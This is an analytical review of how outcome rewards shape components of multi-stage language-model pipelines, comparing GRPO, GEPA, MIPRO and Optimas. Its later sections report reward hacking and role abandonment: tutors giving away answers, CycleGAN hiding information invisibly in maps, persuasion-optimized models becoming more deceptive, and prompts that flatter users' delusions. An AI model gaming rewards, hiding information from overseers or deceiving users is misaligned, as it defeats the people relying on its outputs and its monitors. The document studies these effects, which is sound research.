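Ziems and colleagues suggest that prompt optimization helps GRPO by producing better runs for it to learn from. This fits the mathematics of policy gradients, which can't reinforce a message that the component never sends. With Llama on HoVer, GRPO added only 0.7 points with the original prompts but 4.9 with the optimized ones. With Qwen3, it added 10.4 points with the original prompts but only 2.2 with the optimized ones. The two models started with nearly the same score, so a low starting score can't fully explain the difference. Qwen3 may have produced a wider range of queries, which would give GRPO more to reinforce.

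Prompt optimization also took far less compute. GRPO averaged 71.2 over all three tasks and took about 37 GPU-hours on average, while MIPRO averaged 70.0 and took 1.4. Developers who plan to train the weights anyway can therefore optimize the prompts first with little extra compute.

### A message with two aims

PAPILLON answers private requests with help from a stronger model that the user doesn't trust. The upstream component rewrites the request without private details, and the outside model answers the rewritten version. The downstream component then writes the final response from that answer and the original request. In one example, the user wants an email thanking Sara at FRC for accommodating their disabilities. The rewritten request has to describe the email well enough to get useful help without naming Sara or FRC.

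A language model scores the quality of the response and how much private information leaked, and the reward combines the two scores. The leakage score is local because it depends only on the upstream message. Both scores are needed because rewarding quality alone would encourage the upstream component to forward the request unchanged, and if only leakage counted, it could send an empty message.

Even the combined reward may favour a poor message, because the downstream component can see the original request and manage fairly well alone. Suppose quality and privacy count equally. A careful rewrite gets 0.9 for quality and 1 for privacy, an average of 0.95. An empty message gets 0.7 and 1, an average of 0.85. A clumsy rewrite that leaks some details gets 0.9 and 0.75, an average of about 0.83. If the upstream component produces many clumsy rewrites and few careful ones, training may push it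 towards writing as little as possible.

GRPO raised the real combined score by 7.7 points with Llama and 5.0 with Qwen3. Ziems and colleagues don't report quality and leakage separately, so the gains may come from better privacy protection, more useful requests for help, or both.

### GEPA against GRPO

Agrawal and colleagues also used PAPILLON, where GEPA beat GRPO by 5.2 points. However, GEPA received the score broken down into quality and leakage, while GRPO received only the total. A text optimizer can use such a breakdown directly, which is a practical advantage, but the experiment therefore varied the feedback as well as the optimization method.

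Agrawal and colleagues report that GEPA beat GRPO by an average of 6 percentage points over six tasks, and by up to 19. GRPO won on AIME-2025, a set of competition maths problems, by 38% to 32%, and GEPA led by only 0.7 points on LiveBench-Math. Each of these two tasks uses a single component. On the four pipelines with several components, GEPA improved on the original prompts by an average of 12.4 points and GRPO by 2.3, a difference of about 10 points.

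The largest gaps were on HotpotQA and HoVer, where GEPA's feedback listed the documents still missing at each stage. This extra information probably helped GEPA, but it doesn't fully explain why GRPO did so badly. MIPRO, which learned from scores without the feedback, also beat GRPO, by 12 points on HotpotQA and nearly 9 on HoVer.

GRPO may have been poorly suited to these small training sets, or not tuned well enough. Agrawal and colleagues tried several learning rates and two other settings by hand, but didn't search systematically. They used the GRPO implementation by Ziems and colleagues, and the two papers share several authors. With the same model on a different version of HoVer, Ziems and colleagues gained 10.4 points from GRPO, while Agrawal and colleagues gained 3.3. Ziems and colleagues used 500 training claims instead of 150, trained for 750 steps instead of 500, and scored retrieval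 differently, so the gains aren't directly comparable. GRPO beat MIPRO by 1.7 points in one paper and lost by 8.7 in the other, so it's hard to draw a general conclusion about policy gradients from either.

Most of the GRPO experiments also trained only a small set of added weights, a technique called LoRA. As a check, Agrawal and colleagues trained all the weights of a single query writer in a simplified HoVer pipeline. GEPA kept a similar lead over GRPO, so LoRA probably wasn't the main reason GRPO trailed.

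Agrawal and colleagues also report that GEPA needs up to 35 times fewer runs than GRPO. This figure compares the 678 runs GEPA took to find its best prompts for IFBench with GRPO's entire budget of 24,000. By total budget, GRPO still used between 3 and 10 times as many runs as GEPA on the multi-component pipelines. This comparison slightly favours GRPO, because GEPA's total includes validation runs and GRPO's doesn't.

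### Learning a local reward that predicts the final score

Optimas, the method of Wu, Sarthi and colleagues, gives each component a "local reward" computed from only that component's input and output. Although its inputs are local, the reward is a learned prediction of which output will lead to a better final result.

For component k, let x be its input, y⁺ and y⁻ two possible outputs, rₖ its local reward, and R the final score. The local reward is aligned with the final score if

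rₖ(x, y⁺) ≥ rₖ(x, y⁻) implies E[R | y⁺] ≥ E[R | y⁻]

E is the average over runs of the downstream components, with everything else unchanged. In the rewriter example, an aligned reward must score the keyword query B above the faithful paraphrase A, by any margin, because B leads to right answers 80% of the time and A only 40%.

To learn this ranking, Optimas runs the pipeline up to a component, samples two outputs, and runs the rest of the pipeline on each. The output with the better final score becomes y⁺. A language model with a separate output layer for each component then learns to minimize

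−log σ(rₖ(x, y⁺) − rₖ(x, y⁻))

where σ is the sigmoid function. This loss falls as the reward puts more distance between the better output and the worse one. The labels can be noisy. If the pipeline runs once on each message in the rewriter example, B wins 48% of the comparisons, A wins 8%, and 44% are ties. About one in seven of the useful labels is therefore wrong, though the majority still points to B.

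Optimas then repeats these steps:

1. Pick a component at random.
2. Change its prompt, weights or settings to increase its local reward. For prompts, this means ranking several candidates. For weights, it means reinforcement learning with PPO.
3. Test the new pipeline on a small validation set, and keep the change only if the final score rises.
4. After a successful change, collect new pairs of outputs and update the local rewards.

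The last step is necessary because a change to one component can make the other components' rewards wrong. If the answerer learned to handle full sentences better than keywords, the rewriter's old reward would still be higher for B.

Wu, Sarthi and colleagues prove that a perfectly trained local reward is aligned, and that under further assumptions Optimas reaches a point where no change to a single component would help. Changing several components together may still improve the pipeline. Suppose the pipeline succeeds 60% of the time. Switching to keyword queries alone lowers this to 50%, as does giving the answerer a prompt designed for keywords, but making both changes raises it to 90%. Optimas would reject each change on its own and stay at 60%. MIPRO could find the better combination because it changes several prompts at once.

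### Results on five systems

The five systems give Optimas different things to change:

- **Amazon** predicts a shopper's next purchase. Two small models analyse the shopper's session and the candidate products, and a third component chooses. Optimas trains the weights of the first two and the prompt of the third.
- **PubMedQA** answers medical questions from research abstracts. Optimas changes the prompts of an analyst and a solver, and picks a language model for each.
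- **STaRK-Prime** searches a biomedical database. Optimas changes the prompts of two components that score results, and the weights for combining their scores.
- **HotpotQA** has the same five components as the chain in the TextResNet study. Optimas changes the four prompts and the number of passages retrieved.
- **BigCodeBench** has a code writer, a test writer and a component that writes the final program. Optimas changes all three prompts.

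Optimas had the highest score on every system. Wu, Sarthi and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 11.92% over the best baseline, but their calculation doesn't use the highest baseline score in their results for Amazon and BigCodeBench. With the highest baseline score for every system, the average relative improvement is about 10.6%, or 4 percentage points in absolute terms.

The Optimas paper compares its method with policy gradients on the final score (REINFORCE) only on the Amazon system. Optimas beat REINFORCE by 2.4 points, which is about two shoppers out of 99 and less than the variation between REINFORCE's own runs. Optimas could also change the third component's prompt, while REINFORCE trained only the first two components. MIPRO and TextGrad changed only the third component's prompt on this system, so their low scores don't show how well prompt optimization works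 on earlier components.

The gain on HotpotQA is larger, but another result makes it less certain. In a test of how sensitive Optimas is to its settings, the default settings gave an F1 score of 28.2, below both the main result of 50.5 and the unoptimized pipeline's 33.8. Wu, Sarthi and colleagues don't explain the difference, which might come from shorter runs or different questions. The TextGrad and MIPRO scores on this pipeline match those in the TextResNet study to two decimal places, so the two papers probably share these baseline results and shouldn't count as independent evidence against TextGrad.

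The reported budgets are similar, but the count for Optimas may be too low. For Amazon, Optimas collected 60 initial pairs for each component at two runs per pair, but the reported total of 120 runs covers only one of the three components.

On pairs of outputs not used in training, the learned rewards picked the one with the better expected final score 78% of the time on average, ranging from 65% on PubMedQA to 91% on BigCodeBench. GPT-4o, given 20 examples, was right 50% of the time, no better than chance. This suggests that prompt optimizers that rely on a language model to judge which intermediate output is better may be unreliable, though a model that also reads the final result has an easier task.

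### Whether such a component is still myopic

An Optimas component trains on a reward that depends only on its own input and output, but it is not myopic, because the reward predicts how that output will affect later components. If the prediction is perfect, a rewriter that maximizes it will send the same messages as one that maximizes the final score. The final score never enters the component's update directly, so developers who read only that part of the code could mistake the component for a myopic one. In the terms of Krueger and colleagues, the local reward reveals the incentive to send B, and selecting changes by their final score may reveal it too.

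If the local reward were frozen, the component would keep learning to serve the downstream components as they were when the reward was last trained, so it wouldn't become myopic either.

In the myopic training Lindner describes, people judge a plan before seeing its result, so a plan that works for reasons nobody understands isn't rewarded for working. Optimas learns from observed results, so its local rewards can favour such a plan.

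Developers can inspect a learned local reward before they train the component with it, by comparing the scores it gives to two messages. Wu, Sarthi and colleagues found that one of their rewards gave higher scores to short outputs, which makes sense because the final F1 score penalizes unnecessary words. Developers could also check whether a rewriter's reward gives higher scores to queries that leave out part of the question. With policy gradients on the final score, they would have to look for such omissions in the rewriter's messages during or after training.

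### Missing measurements of the upstream component

None of the three studies reports how well the upstream components did their own tasks before and after optimization, apart from the leakage that forms part of PAPILLON's score. For example, they don't report whether queries became less faithful or notes less accurate.

The HoVer examples in Ziems and colleagues' paper suggest that either outcome is possible. For a claim about two actors in a Marvel series, the untrained query writer asked a full question and found none of the three relevant documents. After GRPO, it wrote "Alex Wise Jessica Stroup Kyle Iron Fist Marvel Cinematic Universe" and found all three. This resembles the shift from A to B in the rewriter example. The note writer, however, seems to have become more accurate. Given a claim that a field was named after the American football player Eli Manning, the untrained note writer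 recorded the claim as fact, although no retrieved passage supported it. After GRPO, it noted that the search results didn't mention such a field. Accurate notes help the query writer look for what is missing, so the final reward may have improved the note writer's own work. Ziems and colleagues chose these examples from cases where GRPO had done best, so the examples don't show how common either change was.

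It is also unclear which component produced the gains. In the GRPO experiments by Ziems and colleagues, all the trained components share one set of weights, so their contributions are hard to separate. This is easier with prompts, because each component has its own. Agrawal and colleagues could have combined GEPA's new prompt for the query writer with the original prompts for the other components and measured how much of the gain remained.

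None of the studies replaced only the downstream component after training. Agrawal and colleagues moved prompts from Qwen3 8B to GPT-4.1 mini, but this changed the model behind every component. A more direct test could replace only the outside model in PAPILLON, which is already separate from the trained components. If the upstream component has learned to describe requests clearly without private details, its messages should also work with a different outside model. If the gain disappears, the component has probably learned wording that suits GPT-4.1 mini specifically.

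## Whether early components abandon their stated role

An early component abandons its stated role if its messages stop being what they are supposed to be while the final result stays as good or improves. Few studies of pipelines measure both the messages and the final result. Two that did, from 2017 and 2019, used small networks that are now mainly of historical interest, but they show clearly what happened to the messages.

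### Photographs hidden in maps

CycleGAN translates images with two networks. One turns an aerial photograph into a street map, and the other turns the map back into a photograph. The first network learns from a local score and an outcome score. For the local score, a separate network scores how much the map looks like a real one. The reconstruction loss serves as the outcome reward and measures how far the second network's photograph is from the original. Because the map's pixel values are continuous, backpropagation carries this loss through the second network into the first.

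A street map leaves out roof colours and tree positions, so many aerial photographs fit the same map, and no network could recover the original photograph from an ordinary map alone. Yet Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, found that photographs reconstructed from the generated maps were nearly identical to the originals. One reconstruction exactly reproduced a pattern of black dots on a white roof, although that area of the map looked plain grey.

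The map contained the dots, but they were too faint to see. When the researchers amplified the contrast, areas that had looked blank showed fine variation. They then damaged the maps to find out which parts the second network used. Random noise with a standard deviation of 3 brightness levels out of 256 disrupted the reconstruction almost as much as noise could, and ordinary JPEG compression destroyed it. Smoother noise, spread over patches of two or more pixels, had little effect. Streets and buildings are coarse features, so the second network made little use of the part of the map that a person would read.

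The local score didn't reveal this because the maps still looked like maps. The rewriter example is different because the keyword query gets a lower local score than the paraphrase. A component can score well locally while encoding other information in features the score doesn't measure. Text has less room for this than an image, but word choice and word order leave some. Developers could check for it by having another model paraphrase each message before the downstream component reads it. If the downstream component relies on the stated meaning, the final result should hardly change.

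Chu and colleagues write that the model learns to "cheat". One of their experiments suggests that training could produce this behaviour without the first network representing its partner or wanting anything from it. They kept the second network fixed, started from an unrelated map, and used gradient descent to adjust the map's pixels until the network produced a photograph of their choice. Invisible adjustments were enough. Since gradient descent alone can find this trick, training could have found it too. The necessary adjustments shrank as training went on, so the second network was also becoming easier to steer. These results are good evidence that training shaped both networks' behaviour, but they provide no evidence that either network pursued the reconstruction as a goal.

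### Translators whose English drifted

With policy gradients, the message can be text. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) uses a task for which people had already written the correct message. One agent translated French image captions into English, and a second translated that English into German. Both agents first learned ordinary translation. The first then trained with REINFORCE, with the log-probability that the second assigned to the correct German as its reward, while the second kept learning to translate whatever it received. In this second stage, the correct English captions were used only to evaluate the message.

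The table gives BLEU scores against human translations. The language model and the image model are described below.

| Training | English message | Final German |
|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Second agent only | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both agents, final reward only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| + image model | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| + language model | 25.05 | 27.66 |
| + language model and image model | 26.24 | 27.86 |

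Training with the final reward alone improved the German by 8 points but worsened the English by 15, which Lee and colleagues call language drift. The German improved by 6 points even when the first agent stayed frozen, because the second agent, which had learned from transcripts of talks, was adapting to image captions. Drift therefore came with only about 2 more points of improvement in the German, and the drifting system's results varied by about 1.5 points between runs.

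The English became repetitive and lost many of its grammatical words. The first agent would have repeated words indefinitely if the researchers hadn't limited each message to the length of the French sentence. Some words also changed meaning. In one run, the first agent used "punk" in 15 of the 35 captions where the correct English had "child". Nothing in the training data linked the two words, but the second agent had learned to translate "punk" into the German word for "child".

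Lee and colleagues tried two additions to the first agent's reward. One was the probability of the message according to a language model, which favours fluent English. The other was an image model's measure of how well the message matched the captioned picture. They call this grounding, because it ties the words to something outside the conversation. With the fluency reward alone, the agent could produce messages that were good English but incomplete, such as "an old man in a jacket" for "an old man in a black jacket". With both additions, the English score almost returned to its original level, and the German score was higher than under any weaker constraint.

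So the drift wasn't necessary for a better final result. As with the format penalties in MHGPO, a local score seems to have helped the early component find better messages. Most of the recovery came from the language model. Adding the image model raised the English score by another 1.2 points in the table, and by 2 points when the language model was trained on Wikipedia. These differences are close to the variation between runs. The researchers found them statistically significant, but they compared individual sentences from only one run of each system, which doesn't account for that variation.

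This kind of drift shows that the reward shaped behaviour, but it doesn't by itself show that the first agent pursued good German. "Punk" could have become a word for "child" by accident. If the first agent sampled it a few times and the second agent began to translate it correctly, each success would have strengthened both habits, without either agent having to predict what the other would do.

### Tutors that give the answer away

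In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) repeat the test with two modern language models and a clearer conflict between role and reward. They trained a tutor to talk a student through maths problems. The student was a frozen Llama 3.1 8B, so only the tutor could change. A tutor is supposed to help without solving the problem, but the outcome reward was how often the student got the answer right afterwards while still able to see the conversation, and the easiest way to raise that reward is to state the answer.

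The full reward also had a penalty for bad teaching:

reward = (student's success rate) − λ × (1 if any judge rejects the conversation, otherwise 0)

The judges were language models that checked whether hints gave away the answer and whether they were helpful. Suppose a student always succeeds after hearing the answer and succeeds 70% of the time after good hints. A penalty of λ = 0.2 lowers the reward for giving the answer away to 0.8, which is still more than the 0.7 for hints, while λ = 0.5 lowers it to 0.5. The penalty has to exceed the advantage of breaking the role, and developers don't know that advantage beforehand.

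| Tutor | Student's improvement (points) | Conversations that gave the solution away |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| λ = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

This is among the strongest evidence that an outcome reward can make a language model abandon its role, because the downstream model was frozen, the experimenters measured both scores before and after training, and a model that had taken no part in training graded the giveaways. Unlike the constraints on the translators, the penalty reduced performance somewhat, but every tutor trained with a penalty still beat the untrained one on both measures. The zigzag in the results between λ = 0.75 and λ = 1.25 suggests that neighbouring rows differ partly by chance.

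A tutor doesn't need a model of the student to give away the answer, because any student who can copy will then get it right. A follow-up shows more clearly what the tutors had learned. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, changed the test so that giving away the answer no longer helped. After the conversation, the student faced a new problem of the same type and could see only its own messages, so the tutor could raise its reward only by influencing what the student wrote.

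A tutor trained on this reward alone still gave the solution away in 61% of conversations, and its students improved just as much. Language models start with a strong habit of answering questions. If giving the solution away earns the same reward as withholding it, the policy gradient is zero and training leaves that habit roughly unchanged. Removing the reward for breaking a role therefore doesn't train a component to keep to that role. Macina and colleagues had to add a fixed penalty for any conversation with a giveaway or a factual error. Because giveaways no longer raised the rest of the reward, one setting of this penalty worked for tutors with 4 to 27 billion weights.

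The reward didn't specify any teaching technique, but the trained 27-billion-parameter tutor asked students to justify their reasoning more than twice as often as before. It also largely stopped assigning independent work, which would benefit a student only after the conversation ended. This drop in independent work counts against the idea that the tutor had acquired the goal of teaching. It is equally consistent with a tutor that pursues the test score and one whose habits were selected by the test score.

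### Queries that suit one search engine

If a query rewriter still writes good queries in a general sense, they should work with more than one search engine. *Annotation-Free Reinforcement Learning Query Rewriting via Verifiable Search Reward* (2025) reports how rewriters trained for one engine performed with another. Each rewriter was a Qwen3 4B model trained with GRPO on search results. A lexical engine matches words, a semantic engine compares meanings, a hybrid engine combines the two, and a multimodal engine handles documents with images. The scores, out of 100, reflect how high the right documents appear among the top three results.

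| Rewriter trained for | Lexical engine | Multimodal engine |
|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 72.90 | 73.84 |
| Lexical engine | 79.66 | 41.30 |
| Semantic engine | 10.28 | 42.29 |
| Hybrid engine | 74.61 | 77.60 |
| Multimodal engine | 21.44 | 82.10 |

Each of the two matched rewriters beat the user's original query by 7 or 8 points on the engine it was trained for. But on the lexical engine, the rewriter trained for semantic search scored 63 points below the original query. This drop shows that its queries were no longer general-purpose. It doesn't prove that they had lost the user's meaning, because they may have been sensible sentences that shared few words with the documents. The hybrid rewriter beat the original query on both engines, which suggests that training against a mixture of receivers keeps messages more widely useful.

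Qi and colleagues found no such collapse when they moved their rewriter to other answering models. This is not very surprising, because all those models read ordinary language, while search engines differ in what they can use. Neither result shows whether a rewriter has learned a habit or a goal, since a rewriter that aimed at good search results would also fail on a new engine if nobody told it about the change.

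A rewriter can also abandon its role by copying the original query unchanged. *SAGE* (2025) points out that this earns a strong reward because modern search engines often do well on the original query. A rewriter could do this early in training, when copying may score higher than its own attempts. For instance, the untrained Qwen3 4B scored slightly below the original query on the multimodal engine.

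### Instructions against rewards

Developers often respond to these risks by writing the role into the prompt. For example, Qi and colleagues instruct their rewriter to improve the question without solving it, but they reward only the final answer. A rewriter that put the solution in the question would earn at least as much reward as one that only clarified it. The tutors are a reason to check whether the rewriter does this.

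Experiments on persuasion suggest that instructions are weak protection when training doesn't reward following them. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) optimized language models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation, even though the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful. These are relative increases, so they don't measure how common deception was before optimization.

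*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) rewarded a sender for changing a receiver's beliefs. Before training, a prompt that defined honest and dishonest strategies reduced the dishonest ones by 6.2% per game for a 4-billion-parameter model and 13.8% for an 8-billion-parameter one. The paper also tested fine-tuning the sender on honest examples first. It concluded that knowing honest strategies doesn't durably prevent dishonest ones if the reward stays the same.

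The sender in a persuasion game comes closer than the translators to having a downstream goal, because it is already prompted to change someone's mind. Training selects ways of doing this. A shift towards deception could mean that the model has inferred what will convince this receiver, or that deceptive phrases became more probable because they tended to succeed. Rates of deception alone can't distinguish these two explanations.

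### Whether drift is unavoidable

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, argue that the conflict between readable text and reward is fundamental. They studied the reasoning that a single model writes before its answer. This reasoning resembles an upstream message in that the reward depends only on the answer, although the same weights write and read it, rather than separate components. They measure drift as the KL divergence (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) between human text and the model's text. They prove that outcome training puts no upper limit on drift, whereas training by imitation does.

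A further theorem is more worrying. For any limit on drift, some model beyond that limit earns a higher reward, so constraining drift constrains the reward. However, Sullivan and Koller measure drift over the reasoning and the answer together, so becoming more certain of the right answer counts as drift. Suppose people who write a certain line of reasoning go on to the right answer 80% of the time, and a model writes exactly the same reasoning but is right with probability p. The divergence is

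0.8 × ln(0.8/p) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/(1 − p))

The drift is 0 at p = 0.8, 0.43 at p = 0.99 and 0.88 at p = 0.999, and it grows without limit as p approaches 1. The model counts as having drifted even if its reasoning hasn't changed by a word. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the theorem allows this, but reply that if the same reasoning now leads to different answers, its meaning must have shifted. That is persuasive for problems where human reasoning usually goes wrong, but much less so where people are usually right and the model is merely more consistent. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that readable messages reduce accuracy in practice. The translators did better with constraints, though Sullivan and Koller cite the opposite result for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, where a penalty for mixing languages made the text easier to read but lowered performance.

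Sullivan and Koller trained three models of 1 to 1.5 billion weights on GSM8K, in some runs by imitation and in others on the final answer. Three other models then predicted each answer from part of the reasoning, without seeing the question. For Llama and Gemma, answers were harder to predict from the reasoning produced after outcome training than from the reasoning produced after imitation. For Qwen there was almost no difference. It could already solve many of the problems and mostly had to learn to stop after its first answer, while Llama and Gemma had to learn something new. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift arises when the task is new to the model.

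This would explain why a language model that already writes good queries might drift little. But three models are weak evidence for it, and Qwen differs from the others in more than familiarity with the task. The comparison is also with models trained to imitate worked solutions, which are unusually explicit, so it doesn't measure how much less readable each model became during outcome training. Llama and Gemma models from separate runs of outcome training also followed one another's reasoning less well than models trained by imitation did. If this holds for larger models, a second model trained on the same task may not be a reliable monitor.

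### What a readable prompt explains

Prompt optimization might seem to avoid the problem, because whatever the optimizer learns ends up in a text. Biddulph and Carroll make this argument in *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, a LessWrong post about research from 2025. They are interested in reward hacking, which means raising a score in ways its designers didn't intend. They used GEPA and reinforcement learning on the same three tasks, each with a deliberately flawed reward:

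- **Hinted questions.** Half of a set of multiple-choice questions came with a hint at a wrong answer, and the reward favoured following the hint.
- **Targeted flattery.** The reward favoured agreeing with a user's delusions, but only if the user had a history of trusting AI advice uncritically.
- **Word chains.** The model built a chain of linked words and criticized its own work. A grader read the criticism, so admitting a flaw could lower the score.

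The word chains are the closest to a pipeline. The criticism is supposed to find faults, but the downstream grader rewards it more for finding none.

In all three tasks, most of the optimized prompts that caused frequent hacking described it. Models that hacked as often after reinforcement learning mentioned it less consistently in their reasoning. The prompt for targeted flattery, for instance, contained instructions to sort users into sceptics and believers, debunk the sceptics' fears and validate the believers' fears. After a language model removed such passages, hacking generally fell and performance on the intended task rose. The comparison with reinforcement learning somewhat favours prompts, because Biddulph and Carroll chose tasks in which a model can hack without reasoning about it first. Prompt optimization was also weaker, since on two of the three tasks no prompt matched the reward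 from reinforcement learning.

A readable prompt still may not explain the model's behaviour. In an early version of the word-chain task, the model often left out the self-criticism before any optimization, so the optimizer didn't need to add this hack to the prompt. The model could keep hacking even though the final prompt showed no sign of it. Biddulph and Carroll fixed this by demanding criticism more forcefully in the task itself, but developers who don't already know about a hack wouldn't know to do this.

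Selection by score can also keep wording for reasons nobody stated. In a few cases, the clean-up removed the description of a hack but left phrases that still caused some of the hacking. An instruction to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance" tended to make the model validate users' delusions, although it looks like advice on style. Telling a model that it was "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script" made it copy a planted answer more often.

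Developers could miss such phrases even if they tested each line of a prompt by deleting it. If either the explicit instruction or the jargon is enough to cause the flattery, deleting only one won't stop it, so both look harmless. A reader of *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* suggests running the optimizer several times to see whether it produces similar prompts, which would help separate wording that matters from wording that appeared by chance in one run.

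An optimized prompt still gives developers a hypothesis they can edit and test. One example bears on whether the model had a goal. The original prompt for targeted flattery opened by telling the model to "maximize reward". Biddulph and Carroll then used an automatic method to cut passages that didn't contribute to the reward. It removed this opening and kept the procedure for sorting users, so the model apparently needed the procedure but not the stated aim. This is only one prompt, but the experiment comes close to the test suggested for GEPA's query writer, and the result points to a habit rather than a goal.

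### Roles or results

Stuhlmüller and Byun made the case for protecting roles on principle in Ought's 2022 argument for supervising the process instead of the outcome. They want systems made of components whose roles make sense independently of the global objective, with each component optimized for how well it fills its role. Their argument is strongest for tasks that have no usable outcome. Nobody can train a policy adviser on the results of its advice thirty years later, but people can judge whether it searched the right studies, discarded the weak ones and summarized the rest fairly. Where outcomes do exist, a sufficiently capable system may learn to make the measurement look good instead of improving the world. If people understand what every component does, there are fewer places for this to happen unnoticed.

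Ought also warns that a component may not do what its name suggests. One of MuZero's three networks looks like a model of the world, but because the three are trained together, it needn't represent the world in a way a person could interpret. Similarly, CycleGAN's maps looked like ordinary maps but also carried hidden information that the system used to reconstruct the original aerial photos.

Ought expects that systems built from understandable parts can stay that way. If someone proposed a change that improved the results but blurred the components' roles, another part of the system would evaluate and reject it. A commenter on the post replies that nobody has explained why developers would install such a rule, since in any real deployment they would be under strong pressure to optimize end to end for whatever they measure. The figures for query rewriters illustrate this pressure, because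 a team that needs only one search engine gives up several points by keeping its queries general.

The same commenter thinks cost is a better defence of modular systems. A company that builds robotic arms could train one network from camera to motor, or it could connect a general vision network to a general movement network. The second option is likely to be cheaper, because many products can share the cost of training each part. Another reply adds that developers have their own reasons to worry about systems whose success they can't explain, since these may fail when conditions change. The results from the rewriters support both points. Specialized queries performed best on one engine but made results worse on another, so a developer who expects to replace components has a commercial reason to preserve their roles.

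The evidence doesn't favour either side in general. For the translators, protecting the role improved the final result, so end-to-end pressure and Ought's advice supported the same design once someone had added the constraint. For the tutors, the two conflicted, and a developer who looked only at students' scores would have chosen the tutor that gave the answers away. Ought describes a compromise for question answering, in which the search strategy learns from ratings of the final answer while other steps learn from human examples. This limits the outcome reward to a component whose messages matter less to human readers, though developers still need to monitor drift in that component.

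### Optimizing in only one direction

Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, has asked when training optimizes in only one direction, a more basic question that he discusses under the name "partial agency". A weather forecaster's error shrinks if either the forecast moves closer to the weather or the weather moves closer to the forecast. Ordinary supervised training adjusts only the forecast, because it treats the recorded weather as fixed. If developers could rely on this, a component could become extremely good at its task without any pressure to steer the rest of the world. Its safety would come from how feedback reaches it and wouldn't depend on it being too weak to find another way to reduce its error.

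A local accuracy score rewards a summary only for fitting the document, while an outcome reward can also reward it for producing a certain reaction in the component that reads it. Freezing the reader during training is a weaker safeguard than using a local score. It prevents a private code like "punk", which needs both components to adapt, but the tutors gave away answers even though their student was frozen.

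The strongest objection is that controlling the feedback determines which behaviour training rewards, but not what kind of model it produces. A model trained only to predict could in principle acquire the goal of lowering the recorded error. If capable enough, it might then alter the record instead of improving its prediction. Defenders answer that training should favour goals that are simple to specify in terms of a model's inputs, and that a goal about a particular location in a computer's memory is not simple in this sense. Critics reply that, with varied data and enough training, training may favour a goal that matches the feedback exactly over a simpler one that matches it roughly. A system that keeps learning could also detect later that the two goals always agree, and switch from one to the other.

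All this is about models far more capable than the translators or the small rewriters, but researchers could test the tutors for a simple version of such a goal. Without further training, they could tell the tutor that gave away 89.5% of its answers that the student will be tested on a different problem with the tutor's words hidden. If the tutor then started teaching, that would suggest it had been pursuing the student's test score and not just following a habit.
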